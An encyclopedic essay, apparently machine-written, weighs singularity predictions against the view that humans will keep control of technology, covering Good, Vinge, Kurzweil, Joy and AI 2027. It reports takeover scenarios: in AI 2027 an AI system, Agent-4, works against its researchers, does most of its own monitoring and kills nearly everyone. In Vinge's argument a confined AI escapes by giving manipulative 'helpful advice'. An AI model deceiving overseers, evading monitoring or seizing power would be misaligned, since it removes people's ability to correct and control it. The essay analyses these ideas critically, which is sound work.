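# The case that humans will keep control of their technologies, against singularity predictions

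## What singularity predictions claim, and what keeping control means

A technological singularity is a predicted break in history after which machines far more capable than people shape events instead of people. Most versions of the prediction rest on an intelligence explosion, a rapid, sustained rise in machine intelligence caused by machines designing better machines. Writers have made such predictions since the mid-twentieth century, some with hope and some with dread. Their critics, including philosophers and computer scientists, reply that people will go on deciding what happens with their technologies, even very capable AI. The dispute is about what machines will be able to do, how soon, and what it would mean for people to be in control.

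### From Good to AI 2027

Predictions that machines will take control are nearly as old as the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to surpass human abilities before long and at some stage to take control.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for the singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an "ultraintelligent machine", which he defined as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely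 than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, attached the word "singularity" to this event. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, found the word in an old remark by John von Neumann, who seems to have meant ordinary technical progress that keeps getting faster. Vinge used it to mean the creation of superhuman intelligence. He thought this might happen through a computer, a large network together with its users, an interface so close that its users count as superhuman, or a biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Good had called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge rejected that condition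 because he thought such a machine would no more be a tool of humans than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. By Vinge's account, most participants in a 1992 workshop on machine thinking accepted this estimate. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes at length from Moravec's book *Robot*, in which he describes how placental mammals from the north displaced almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years after a land bridge joined the Americas. Moravec expected robots to displace people in the same way in a completely free market, because competing robot industries would drive the price of matter, energy and space beyond human reach. But he added that markets are not completely free, and that governments could tax the robot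 industries and keep people in high style, "perhaps for a long while".

The inventor Ray Kurzweil turned the expectation into a promise. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes people who gain near immortality by merging with robotic technology. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) defines the singularity as a period of technological change so fast and so deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed" (quoted in MIT Libraries' *Year 145*, 2011). Kurzweil set the date at 2045 by extrapolating computing power. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he calculated that by the mid-2040s the computing capacity people produce each year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. He ruled out the early 2030s because he thought the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough. His later book *The Singularity Is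 Nearer* keeps the 2045 date.

The best-known recent version is a story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. OpenBrain builds AI agents (AI systems that use software tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little human direction) and sets them to work on AI research. In the faster of the story's two branches, the company has a system that outdoes the best human coder by March 2027, one that does all the intellectual work of AI research by August, and one much better than the best human at every cognitive task by December. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. One of them, Eli Lifland, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they had tried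 to make the story as plausible as its level of detail allowed. He granted that a vague forecast is more likely to come true, but said that a detailed one is more useful to think with.

### One set of premises, two endings

In both endings of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best system, Agent-4, is working against them. In one ending, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Two years of prosperity follow, and in 2030 a descendant of Agent-4 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company backtracks and builds a safer system, and people get cures for many diseases, a basic income and colonies across the solar system. The two worlds look the same for a surprisingly long time. Both endings include almost the same passage about 2028, with a different system's name, in which people lose their jobs and are happy about it because AI systems in government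 manage the change so well.

Older texts also place utopia and catastrophe close together. Moravec described human extinction and a comfortable retirement on the same page, with the outcome depending on tax policy. Vinge found that the best singularity he could hope for, with immortality and minds that merge and grow, looked much like his worst case from another angle. The philosopher David Thorstad notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that people expect to live on as digital copies of themselves if all goes well, and expect machines able to make humanity "extinct, impotent or irrelevant at will" if all goes badly. Both outcomes require machines far beyond human intelligence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that utopians and dystopians alike treat AI as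 something like a separate species.

A good objection to the shared premises therefore weakens the optimists' case as much as the pessimists'. Anyone who shows that machine self-improvement would stall removes a reason both to fear extinction in 2030 and to expect immortality in 2045. A good outcome also doesn't mean that people kept control. Kurzweil's merged beings may be in charge of their world, but it is debatable whether they are still the people whose control was in question.

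### The argument in four steps

Behind most of these predictions lies an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

1. Machines will match human abilities.
2. They will then improve themselves ever faster.
3. Their capability will quickly become power over society.
4. People will not be able to stop or redirect them.

Conclusion: machines, and not people, will decide what happens.

This is a reconstruction, but its parts are easy to find. Good supplied the first two. *AI 2027* has the fullest account of the third, in which AI systems win authority through ordinary lobbying and good advice, then direct the construction of factories that make a million robots a month. Vinge gave two reasons for the fourth. He argued that laws against superhuman machines would fail because the economic and military advantage of automation is so great that a ban only ensures that someone else builds them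 first. He also argued that confinement would fail, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would, over years of his own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free.

Critics attack different premises and disagree with one another. Some deny that machines will ever match human abilities. Vinge named the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle as the respected doubters of his day, and Thorstad lists later ones. By Joy's account of a conversation in a hotel bar in 1998, Searle's objection was that robots could not be conscious. That defeats the first premise only if matching human abilities requires consciousness, and a machine might design better machines without being conscious.

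Thorstad instead grants, for the sake of argument, that artificial systems may come close to human intelligence, and disputes the claim that their intelligence will grow ever faster. He argues that a claim this strong needs very good evidence and that its leading defenders have not produced it. He does not argue that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible.

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute the step from capability to power. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting firms and institutions to adopt those products. They argue that each has its own speed limit, so the effects on society will take decades. They also dispute neighbouring premises, rejecting any very fast takeoff and calling "superintelligence", as people usually conceive it, an incoherent idea. Still, in the world they describe, AI is far more advanced than it is today,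 and much of people's work is to control it.

Two quite different groups reject the premise that people cannot stop the machines. Engineers have proposed technical restraints. Eric Drexler, known for his writing on nanotechnology, thought that people could surround superhuman devices with rules or physical barriers and so examine and use their results safely. Vinge meant his example of the prisoner to refute this proposal. Others, including the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, look to governments. In July 2026 the organisation published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it presents as a recommendation and not a prediction. In it the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that the plan rests on a "verified slowdown" between the two countries. People who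 hold this view can accept the first three premises and still think that the fourth is true only as long as governments do not act. They reject technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society adapts to it. Narayanan and Kapoor reject it too, although they consider drastic interventions of this sort harmful.

These objections do not form a single theory. Someone who thinks software can never match a mind has no need for a treaty, so those who want one presumably think it can. A critic who denies only the last premise has the hardest case to make, having accepted that the machines are enormously capable, still improving and already influential.

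The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold. Suppose someone gives each premise a probability of 70 per cent, assuming that the ones before it are true. The chance that all four hold is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. Humans could also lose control in other ways even if one of the premises is false, and any such possibility adds to the total probability.

In another well-known scenario, humans lose control gradually by coming to depend on machines. Joy's essay reprints a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the murderer known as the Unabomber, that Kurzweil had quoted a year earlier. In the passage, people hand over decisions one at a time because the machines' decisions give better results. Eventually the decisions that keep society running are too complex for humans to make, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". This scenario requires capable machines,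 but not machines that improve themselves ever faster or seize power, so refuting the intelligence explosion does not refute it. More recent writers use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a slow loss of human influence, without a takeover, as institutions come to depend on AI instead of people.

### Two kinds of control, and who holds them

"Control" covers at least two abilities, and people can have one without the other. Oversight is people's ability to see what a particular system does, correct it and stop it. Collective steering is societies' ability to decide whether, how fast and for what purposes to develop and use a technology.

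A society can closely control each machine it uses and still be unable to give up the technology quickly. In a city that depends on cars, the driver watches the road, steers and brakes, a mechanic can open the bonnet, and the police can take the car off the street. This is about as good as oversight gets. But if the residents decided they would rather live without cars, they would still need them for some time, because only cars and lorries reach their jobs, schools and food shops. A council that banned them overnight would leave residents hungry within a week. Over twenty years, the same council could lay tramlines, tax parking and move the schools, so collective steering is weak but not absent. How much steering a society has depends on how long it can wait and what it can give up.

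People can also lose oversight of a technology and keep collective steering. A car whose brakes have failed is beyond its driver's oversight, but a government that can order every car of that model off the road still has plenty of collective steering. So evidence about one ability does not settle whether people have the other. A test in which engineers shut down an AI system on command is evidence of oversight, but it is little evidence of whether a country whose hospitals and banks run on such systems could decide to do without them.

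Overseeing an AI system requires understanding what it is doing and being able to stop it, and these abilities can fail at different times. In the grim ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff first lose the ability to understand. They can barely follow the research, and the system they are supposed to monitor does most of the monitoring. Late in 2027 people could probably still shut the system down, but nobody tries, because the evidence they see looks reassuring and officials have come to rely on the system's advice every day. The scenario is fiction and proves nothing about real systems, but it does show that being able to shut a system down is of little use to people who cannot tell when they should.

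Human control also depends on which humans have it. Kaczynski's passage considers the case in which humans keep control of the machines. The average man might control his own car or computer, while a tiny elite controls the large systems. The hopeful ending of *AI 2027* comes close to this. Humans stay in charge through an Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. Voters at town halls ask the Vice President who controls the AIs and get an answer without details. *AI 2027* leaves open whether the committee ever gives up its power.

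Critics of the singularity do not always say which of these meanings they intend. When Narayanan and Kapoor predict that control will lie mainly with "people and organizations", they mean humans rather than machines. They also expect the harms of AI to resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, including inequality. Their prediction could therefore come true even if most people have little say in how AI is used.

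## Society as a brake on technology: Brown and Duguid's reply to Bill Joy

In April 2000, Bill Joy warned in *Wired* that new technologies might wipe out the human species. People in the industry listened because he was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy was worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, the building of devices molecule by molecule. He thought these more dangerous than nuclear weapons because their products might copy themselves, so that one engineered germ or microscopic machine could become billions. An atomic bomb also requires rare materials, protected information and large plants, whereas Joy expected that a few people with the right knowledge would be able to make a plague, or a tiny "replicator" that turns the living world to dust. And because companies were developing all three technologies for profit,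 nobody could confine the work to a national laboratory.

Joy predicted that molecular electronics would become a very profitable industry within the decade. He thought "assemblers", machines that build things out of individual molecules, would quite likely be possible within twenty years. He expected computers to be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by about 2030, and from there he saw only a small step to a robot species that makes improved copies of itself.

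Joy wrote that people were entering the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". He thought there was still time to change course, but that nobody was trying. He rejected technical shields because an artificial immune system strong enough to protect all life from replicators might also attack it. That left "relinquishment", his term for giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. He admitted that policing such a ban in commercial laboratories would require inspections on an unprecedented scale and scientists brave enough to report their employers.

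John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher in social and cultural studies at Berkeley, answered Joy the same month. *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000) sets out their argument in a few pages, and *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) develops it into a full essay. They accept that the dangers are real, but argue that Joy looked for brakes in the technology and in the consciences of individual scientists, when most of the brakes are in courts, regulators, markets, protest movements and professional bodies. Their case is about how society steers technology collectively, and they say much less about oversight.

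### Counting from one to a million

The essay begins with failed forecasts. In 1940 R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, told magazine readers that uranium-235 would soon heat, light and power their homes. A reactor the size of a typewriter would drive the family car, though most journeys would be by family rocket, and the cheap energy would do away with classes, cities and nations. Langer conceded that nobody had yet worked any of it out, but he thought only "difficulties of detail" remained. A 1945 book predicted that carmakers would replace all 30 million registered American cars within a few years, though no one had developed a nuclear car engine. As late as 1974, Brown and Duguid report, experts expected some 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century. About 100 were running in 2001, with no more being built, and the country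 has fewer than 100 reactors today. Brown and Duguid give no source for the 4,000, which may be too high, but even a forecast of 1,000 would have been about ten times the actual number.

In their shorter reply, Brown and Duguid say forecasters go wrong by counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million". Once someone takes the first step, the forecaster treats all the later ones as trivial. They argue that Joy did this when he went from computer simulations of molecular machines to machines running out of control, and from a peptide that can copy itself to a species of robots.

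Forecasters also look at one technology alone and leave out whatever else is going on. Many people in the 1990s expected the internet to let office workers leave their employers and set up on their own at home. Brown and Duguid checked this against American labour statistics, and found that 1994 to 1999 was the first five-year span since 1960 in which the number of self-employed people outside farming fell. The internet was spreading fast and people were leaving self-employment to join organisations. (Millions of office workers did move home in 2020. The technology had been ready for years, and it took a pandemic to make employers use it.)

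Enthusiasts and doomsayers both make the mistake of technological determinism. *Wired* had spent most of a decade celebrating digital technology and telling its readers that government was in the way. Brown and Duguid remark that when the magazine printed Joy's warning, the mood swung straight from euphoria to despair, because both moods rest on determinism. People who never looked for ways to restrain technology while they liked where it was heading will hardly know where to find them when they stop liking it.

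The nuclear examples are good evidence that forecasters get things wrong, but weaker evidence that society slows technology. The nuclear car failed because engineers had no way to make one, not because society stopped it. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the building of the first atomic bombs, wrote in 1945 that cars and aeroplanes would not run on nuclear power. Nuclear power stations are better evidence of society's influence. Brown and Duguid list protesters, worried neighbours, regulators, rival gas and coal producers and high costs, which together greatly slowed construction.

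But Joy was afraid of weapons and accidents, and there the nuclear record looks quite different. By his account, a plan to put nuclear work under an international agency failed in 1946, the Soviet Union exploded a bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both powers had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. So the societies that held back nuclear power did not hold back the hydrogen bomb. Customers, investors and people near a proposed site can each refuse a power station, but a frightened government can build weapons without their consent.

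### Engineered crops

Brown and Duguid's best recent example was genetically modified food. In the late 1990s, supporters and opponents alike assumed that the large chemical and farming companies promoting it would succeed. Then European campaigners used the law and regulators against it, Indian protesters attacked seed companies, and shoppers turned away from it. Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. Archer Daniels Midland refused grain that might contain StarLink, an engineered corn. StarLink's maker, Aventis CropScience, had earned less than a million dollars from licensing it and was spending hundreds of millions on the clean-up. One supporter of the technology told the *New York Times* that food biotechnology was dead.

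Joy's essay reported that more than half of the world's soybeans and a third of its corn already carried genes from other species. Those were probably the American shares, not the world's, but even so, crop engineering was hardly in retreat. Engineered soybeans and corn have since become the norm in the United States, Brazil and Argentina, as has engineered cotton in India, despite protests. The European Union still grows very little of any engineered crop.

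Brown and Duguid were therefore right that no one could have predicted this from the technology alone, but wrong if they took the uproar of 2000 for the final result. Different societies took the technology in different directions, which supports their claim that technology and society shape each other, which they call co-evolution. But this does little to answer Joy's worry, because a ban in France doesn't stop a laboratory elsewhere from producing a dangerous organism. Someone trying to start a plague also doesn't depend on customers, as food companies do.

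### What a replicator needs

The part of the essay that deals most directly with Joy concerns self-replication. It starts with Thomas Malthus, the economist who argued in the eighteenth century that people would multiply faster than their food. He supposed that population, if nothing checks it, doubles every 25 years, while food production grows by the same fixed amount in each such period. Two centuries contain eight periods, so population would grow 2⁸ = 256 times and food only 1 + 8 = 9 times. By Brown and Duguid's reckoning the world's population had in fact grown about sixfold by 2000, and food production had kept pace. (There are now more than eight billion people, and growth is slowing.)

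The comparison as stated is a little unfair to Malthus, who expected hunger to prevent the population from growing to 256 times its size, as a passage in Brown and Duguid's own notes shows. But the way growth stayed within bounds does count against him. Farms became far more productive, and people who moved to cities and grew richer chose to have fewer children. His theory implies that the best-fed countries should have the largest families, but roughly the opposite is true.

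Brown and Duguid draw from Malthus the general point that nothing replicates on its own. Every replicator depends on surroundings that supply what it needs and contain nothing that destroys it, and people can often change those surroundings. They describe a tropical seaweed that had escaped from aquariums and was smothering the sea floor off France and California. It flourished because conditions there suited it, it had no predators, and the native seaweeds it was crowding out could not act together to stop it. People can act against replicators, and they do so by washing their hands, writing sanitary codes, tracing infections and disconnecting computers from networks. Artificial replicators should be even easier to contain because, according to Ralph Merkle, one of the main advocates of nanotechnology, they work only in carefully controlled artificial environments.

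The seaweed's later history fits this rather well. In California, divers covered the patches with tarpaulins and poisoned them with chlorine, and in 2006 officials declared the seaweed gone. In the Mediterranean, it had spread too far for this treatment by the time anyone seriously tried to remove it. So changing a replicator's surroundings works best early, when there is little of it and somebody is watching.

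Brown and Duguid's treatment of disease is less convincing. They argue that a virus that kills too efficiently limits itself by destroying its hosts. But a virus can spread to new hosts before it makes the first one ill, and then it loses little if that host dies. A germ designed as a weapon also needs to spread around the world only once. People did a great deal to change Covid-19's surroundings, closing schools and borders and producing vaccines within a year, but millions still died. This is consistent with Brown and Duguid's claim, because they expect real and possibly savage damage from these technologies and deny only that it is likely to destroy society as a whole.

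They add that fear itself does damage. Malthus's arithmetic made the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century look respectable, and people who believe an exaggerated threat today might come to see civil liberties as a luxury. The concern also applies to Joy's remedy, which would require inspections.

### New institutions, and how long they take

Brown and Duguid agree with Joy that existing institutions may well be too weak for new dangers. They conclude that people should invent new ones, and give two cases in which people did. Cars, telephones, electric power and mass migration unsettled the United States at the end of the nineteenth century. Drawing on the political scientist Robert Putnam, they describe the many new institutions that followed, from antitrust law to the Red Cross, the NAACP and the parent-teacher association. Later, in the atomic age, people created regulators and disarmament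 campaigns.

In both cases the institutions came after the trouble. The cities had been filthy and corrupt for years before reformers cleaned them up, and the nuclear regulators came after Hiroshima. Joy had seen this problem. He recalled Churchill's joke that Americans always do the right thing once they have tried everything else, and objected that with self-replicating technology, waiting that long may be too late. Brown and Duguid reply, in effect, that institutions also give people time, because delay and hesitation are useful when speed is part of the danger. That is true of a technology that has to pass through institutions before it is released. If it can escape from a single laboratory, the institutions have to be there beforehand. Brown and Duguid give two examples of institutions that were, research guidelines from the National Institutes of Health and competing laboratories that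 monitor one another.

### Kurzweil, More and Bringsjord

Other critics of Joy accepted his predictions about the machines but disagreed with him about what to do. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) says he had often defended Joy against people who called the technologies impossible. He argues that these people assume progress will continue at its present pace, when the pace is rising exponentially. Brown and Duguid distrust extrapolations like Kurzweil's.

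Kurzweil rejects giving up whole fields. He thinks nanotechnology is the result of a long trend towards smaller devices, advanced by many separate projects, so a ban would drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people. He proposes "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. Researchers would agree, for instance, never to build a device that can replicate in the natural environment. They could also use a design of Merkle's in which every replicator has to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, so that a runaway one could be cut off.

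He offers the computer virus as a test case, since nobody had to deal with one a few decades earlier. People feared that viruses would wreck computer networks, but defences developed alongside them, and he puts the damage at much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers. He answers the objection that computer viruses don't kill anyone by saying that this is why people are so relaxed about them, and that they would fight a deadly replicator far harder. No doubt they would try harder, but a computer can be wiped and restored the next morning, and much of the defence against viruses depends on learning from machines that are already infected.

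Max More, a philosopher who believed people should use technology to move beyond their biological limits, was much harsher. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he calls relinquishment unworkable and unethical. He argues that six billion people will never agree to forgo technologies that promise them medicine, wealth and weapons. If they could not stop the spread of nuclear arms, which are terrifying and fairly easy to detect, they will not stop the spread of these technologies. He thinks a partial ban would be worse than none because it would disarm those who obeyed it, and that under relinquishment billions would go on suffering from diseases the technologies might cure. He wants open societies to move faster so that they have the defences first. This assumes that defence can keep up with attack, which Joy had given reasons to doubt.

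More and Kurzweil are optimistic about where technology is going, but their view fits awkwardly with the belief that people will stay in charge of it. Both describe its general advance as something nobody can refuse. Kurzweil calls it an economic imperative, and More says that people can't prevent the rise of non-biological intelligence and should merge with it. Both are closer to determinism than Joy was on whether societies can steer technology.

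Selmer Bringsjord (2006), who works on logic and robots, asks how people can know in advance that a robot will obey the ethical code its human overseers have chosen, and presents Joy as the leading pessimist, who thinks they can't. Bringsjord's answer, in a set of slides, is to govern robots' behaviour by computational logic, meaning formal rules from which a program can work out what it may do. A critic in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* objected that an intelligent machine has to learn its own model of the world from experience, and that what it learns is liable to override ethical rules written in logic. The same critic complained that Bringsjord discussed Joy's worries only to dismiss them, because he was very sceptical that intelligent machines were possible. The objection about learning is stronger now, because today's leading systems get their abilities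 from training rather than from written rules, so they contain no list of permitted actions to check.

### The five-year-old

Brown and Duguid were also sceptical about intelligent machines. They wrote in 2001 that, after years of startling advances, computer science was almost as far as ever from building a machine with the learning abilities, language, common sense or social skills of a five-year-old. They expected robots to lack common sense for a long time. They also reported that experts at a robotics conference in 2000 were asked to rate, from zero to five, the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings, and settled on zero.

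This was a fair description of the machines of 2001 but a badly wrong guide to the next 25 years, especially on language. Programs now converse fluently on almost any subject and write working software. A five-year-old is still better at getting dressed and learns to talk from far fewer words, but the gap in language has clearly narrowed.

The mistake is a version of the one Brown and Duguid accuse others of making. The talking machines of their day followed fixed paths designed to avoid the full difficulty of language, and they assumed that later ones would too. They had even noted that forecasters rarely predict explosive growth when it does come, so they should have been as unsure about slow progress as about fast progress.

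Brown and Duguid's criticism of forecasters does not depend on how well machines can talk, and neither does their history of reactors and crops. That ability also doesn't determine whether a government can regulate a technology or customers can refuse it. The point about surroundings still applies to software, which can copy itself only where there are computers and electricity, both of which people own.

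The argument applies less well to an intelligent replicator than to a seaweed. In Brown and Duguid's account, people win because only they can organise, which the two call an essential and "perhaps uniquely human" part of the response to threats. But a machine that can use language might be able to work out what its opponents are planning and bribe them to leave, which a seaweed cannot do. People would then no longer be the only side with that advantage.

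Brown and Duguid partly anticipated this. They wrote that artificial life would remain harmless at least until such machines could, among themselves, hold a debate, design a laboratory, survive a committee meeting or reach an agreement. Taken literally, this is a condition, though in 2001 it read as a joke about how far off such machines were. Programs already do some of the things on the list, so the essay offers much less comfort about intelligent machines than it did when they wrote it. Its argument about germs and mindless replicators is about as good as it ever was.

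### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Brown and Duguid end by more or less thanking Joy for raising the alarm. They argue that people who give such warnings can become "self-unfulfilling" prophets, whose predictions fail because society listens and acts to prevent the disaster. It would therefore be foolish to ignore the next warning just because earlier ones did not come true. They hope that Joy, too, will be proved wrong because people listened.

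This point has some merit, but it makes the dispute very hard to settle. If 50 years pass without a catastrophe, Joy's supporters can say that his warning worked, and his critics can say that there was never much to fear. A catastrophe would settle the dispute, but too late for the answer to be of much use.

Brown and Duguid believe that society will respond to the threat, but this reassurance can also defeat itself. If everyone believed them and relaxed, nobody would do the hard work they say the response requires. They insist that they are not encouraging complacency, and they accuse Joy of encouraging fatalism, since people who think doom is inescapable may not bother to resist it either.

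One way to tell whether a warning helped prevent what it predicted is to look at what people did in between, and whether it could have made the difference. In their shorter reply, Brown and Duguid say that Malthus helped to prevent the future he foresaw. Yet the causes they name a year later, better farming and smaller urban families, have no obvious connection to his warning, and the policy it did influence was the Poor Laws. Malthus seems simply to have been mistaken. Oppenheimer, whom they name in the longer essay, is a better example, because governments did build institutions to deal with the dangers he described, although we can't know how the Cold War would have gone without them.

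Joy's warning can also be checked against what happened in nanotechnology. Governments did not give up the field. *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us—Revisited*, a later article on the website of the campaigner Ralph Nader, describes tens of thousands of scientists and engineers still producing theories and applications with little thought for their overall effect. Joy had allowed twenty years for assemblers, but by 2020 nobody had built one. Brown and Duguid had said that the field had no route from simulation to working device, and this explains the lack of assemblers better than any restraint by society.

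## What failed predictions and the predictors' motives show

Joy's molecular assemblers and Langer's atomic car are among the many predicted inventions that did not arrive on time. Many people think so many missed predictions are reason enough to doubt the singularity. Others suspect that the people who predict it want it to be true or make money from it. Both arguments are indirect, because someone could make either without knowing anything about what the machines can do.

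According to the argument from failure, people have predicted machines as intelligent as humans since the 1950s, and none has arrived by its predicted date. Today's forecasts are of the same kind, the argument goes, so they will probably fail too.

### What the early forecasters said

The usual example is Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, who predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Writers often date this prediction to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many old forecasts, found it in a 1960 text. Simon went on to say there that people would keep an economic advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving machines and dealing with customers face to face, so he may not have meant a machine that matches the whole human mind. Even on that weaker reading the forecast failed, because the machines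 of 1980 could not do most human work. His 1957 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years was off by thirty years.

In 1962 Good guessed that the explosion would come in 1978, but by 1970 he had pushed his date back and expected the ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, probably deserves less blame for failed predictions than his reputation suggests. A reporter for *Life* quoted him in 1970 as promising a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied having said it. The same article made errors elsewhere. It called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could travel about the Moon for months on its own.

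The profession as a whole was more cautious than its famous members. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected human-level machines within twenty years and 32 per cent in twenty to fifty. The largest group, 42 per cent, thought it would take more than fifty years, and they have not been proved wrong. Muehlhauser reports that by the mid-1970s most researchers had learned to guard against overly optimistic predictions.

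Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 dated predictions, only 15 of which had already failed. About a third of the predictions they classed as expert put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. That distance is convenient for forecasters, who get credit for working on something important and may well have retired before anyone can check. Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, a claim people still repeat. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, Armstrong and Sotala agree that the finding was wrong, and had apparently misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how each person arrived at a date. They had counted Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each as both expert and non-expert.

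When Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by occupation, the cluster mostly remained. Of the predictions by researchers working on general AI, 54 per cent fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent of those by other AI researchers.

Kurzweil himself has not pushed back his dates. He still predicts that a computer will pass the Turing test, by being taken for a human in conversation, by 2029, and that the singularity will come by 2045. His nearer-term predictions have had mixed results. He expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by about 1998, and one did in 1997, but he also expected people in 2009 to dictate most of their text to computers. Such a list is hard to score fairly. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that old long-range forecasts in general are often too vague to judge and rarely come with a stated degree of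 confidence.

### When the experts were too slow

Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares two surveys in which Katja Grace asked AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a good history essay for school. Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, found that the 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted six milestones too early and six too late. For the researchers surveyed in 2022, nine milestones came sooner than expected and none came later. Some of the nine had already happened when the researchers answered. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey and met five milestones that they had put four to ten years away.

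The answers also depended on the wording of the question. In 2016 Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2061. When Grace asked about every occupation instead of every task, the median answer was 2138.

Alexander suspects that many respondents gave whatever timeframe sounded reasonable for a problem of that difficulty, regardless of the year. Someone who always says "ten years" is far too optimistic when the technology is forty years away and far too pessimistic when it is three months away. If he is right, the same habit may explain the errors of both Simon's generation and the experts of 2022, and we can't use it to predict whether a forecaster's next error will be optimistic or pessimistic.

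More recent forecasters have predicted AI's test scores more accurately than its earnings or public concern about it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, mostly junior and worried about AI, who made forecasts for 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. They underestimated how much OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be earning between them by December, forecasting $16 billion a year when the figure was about $30 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6 per cent did.

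The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, concludes from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, 2026). By contrast, Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, a prediction that *2025 in AI predictions* grades as mostly false.

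Among the 421 forecasters, those who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 predicted the year's developments about as well as those who expected it later. This makes it hard to settle the matter by track record. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree completely about what the scores will lead to.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo had a good record before he wrote *AI 2027*. In 2021 he published a forecast of the next five years, and he got nearly all of it right, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Alexander writes that blog, so the assessment is a friendly one. Kokotajlo's misses included expecting American limits on chip exports in 2024 and an AI victory at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, both of which came in 2022.

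The dates in *AI 2027* were also meant seriously. Lifland told AXRP that the story's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. In early 2026 the team checked its predictions for 2025, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress overall was about 65 per cent as fast as in the story. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. The team had also predicted that the best system would score 85 per cent on a standard set of programming problems by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5.

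Another measure was the time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. The team's published graph contained an error, so the grade depends on what progress is compared with. Progress was about two-thirds as fast as the graph showed, but slightly ahead of a typical run of the model behind it.

In August 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded the story again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts real progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the story's pace and uses 75 as its working figure. They left out some older predictions, including the programming scores for mid-2025, so the change of questions may explain part of the rise from 65. They also admit that some predictions were wrong. China had not merged its AI projects, the companies' security was worse than in the story, and the survey they had chosen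 showed no rise in public concern. They calculate that at 75 per cent of the story's pace, the leading AI company would rather do without its human programmers than without AI by mid-2027.

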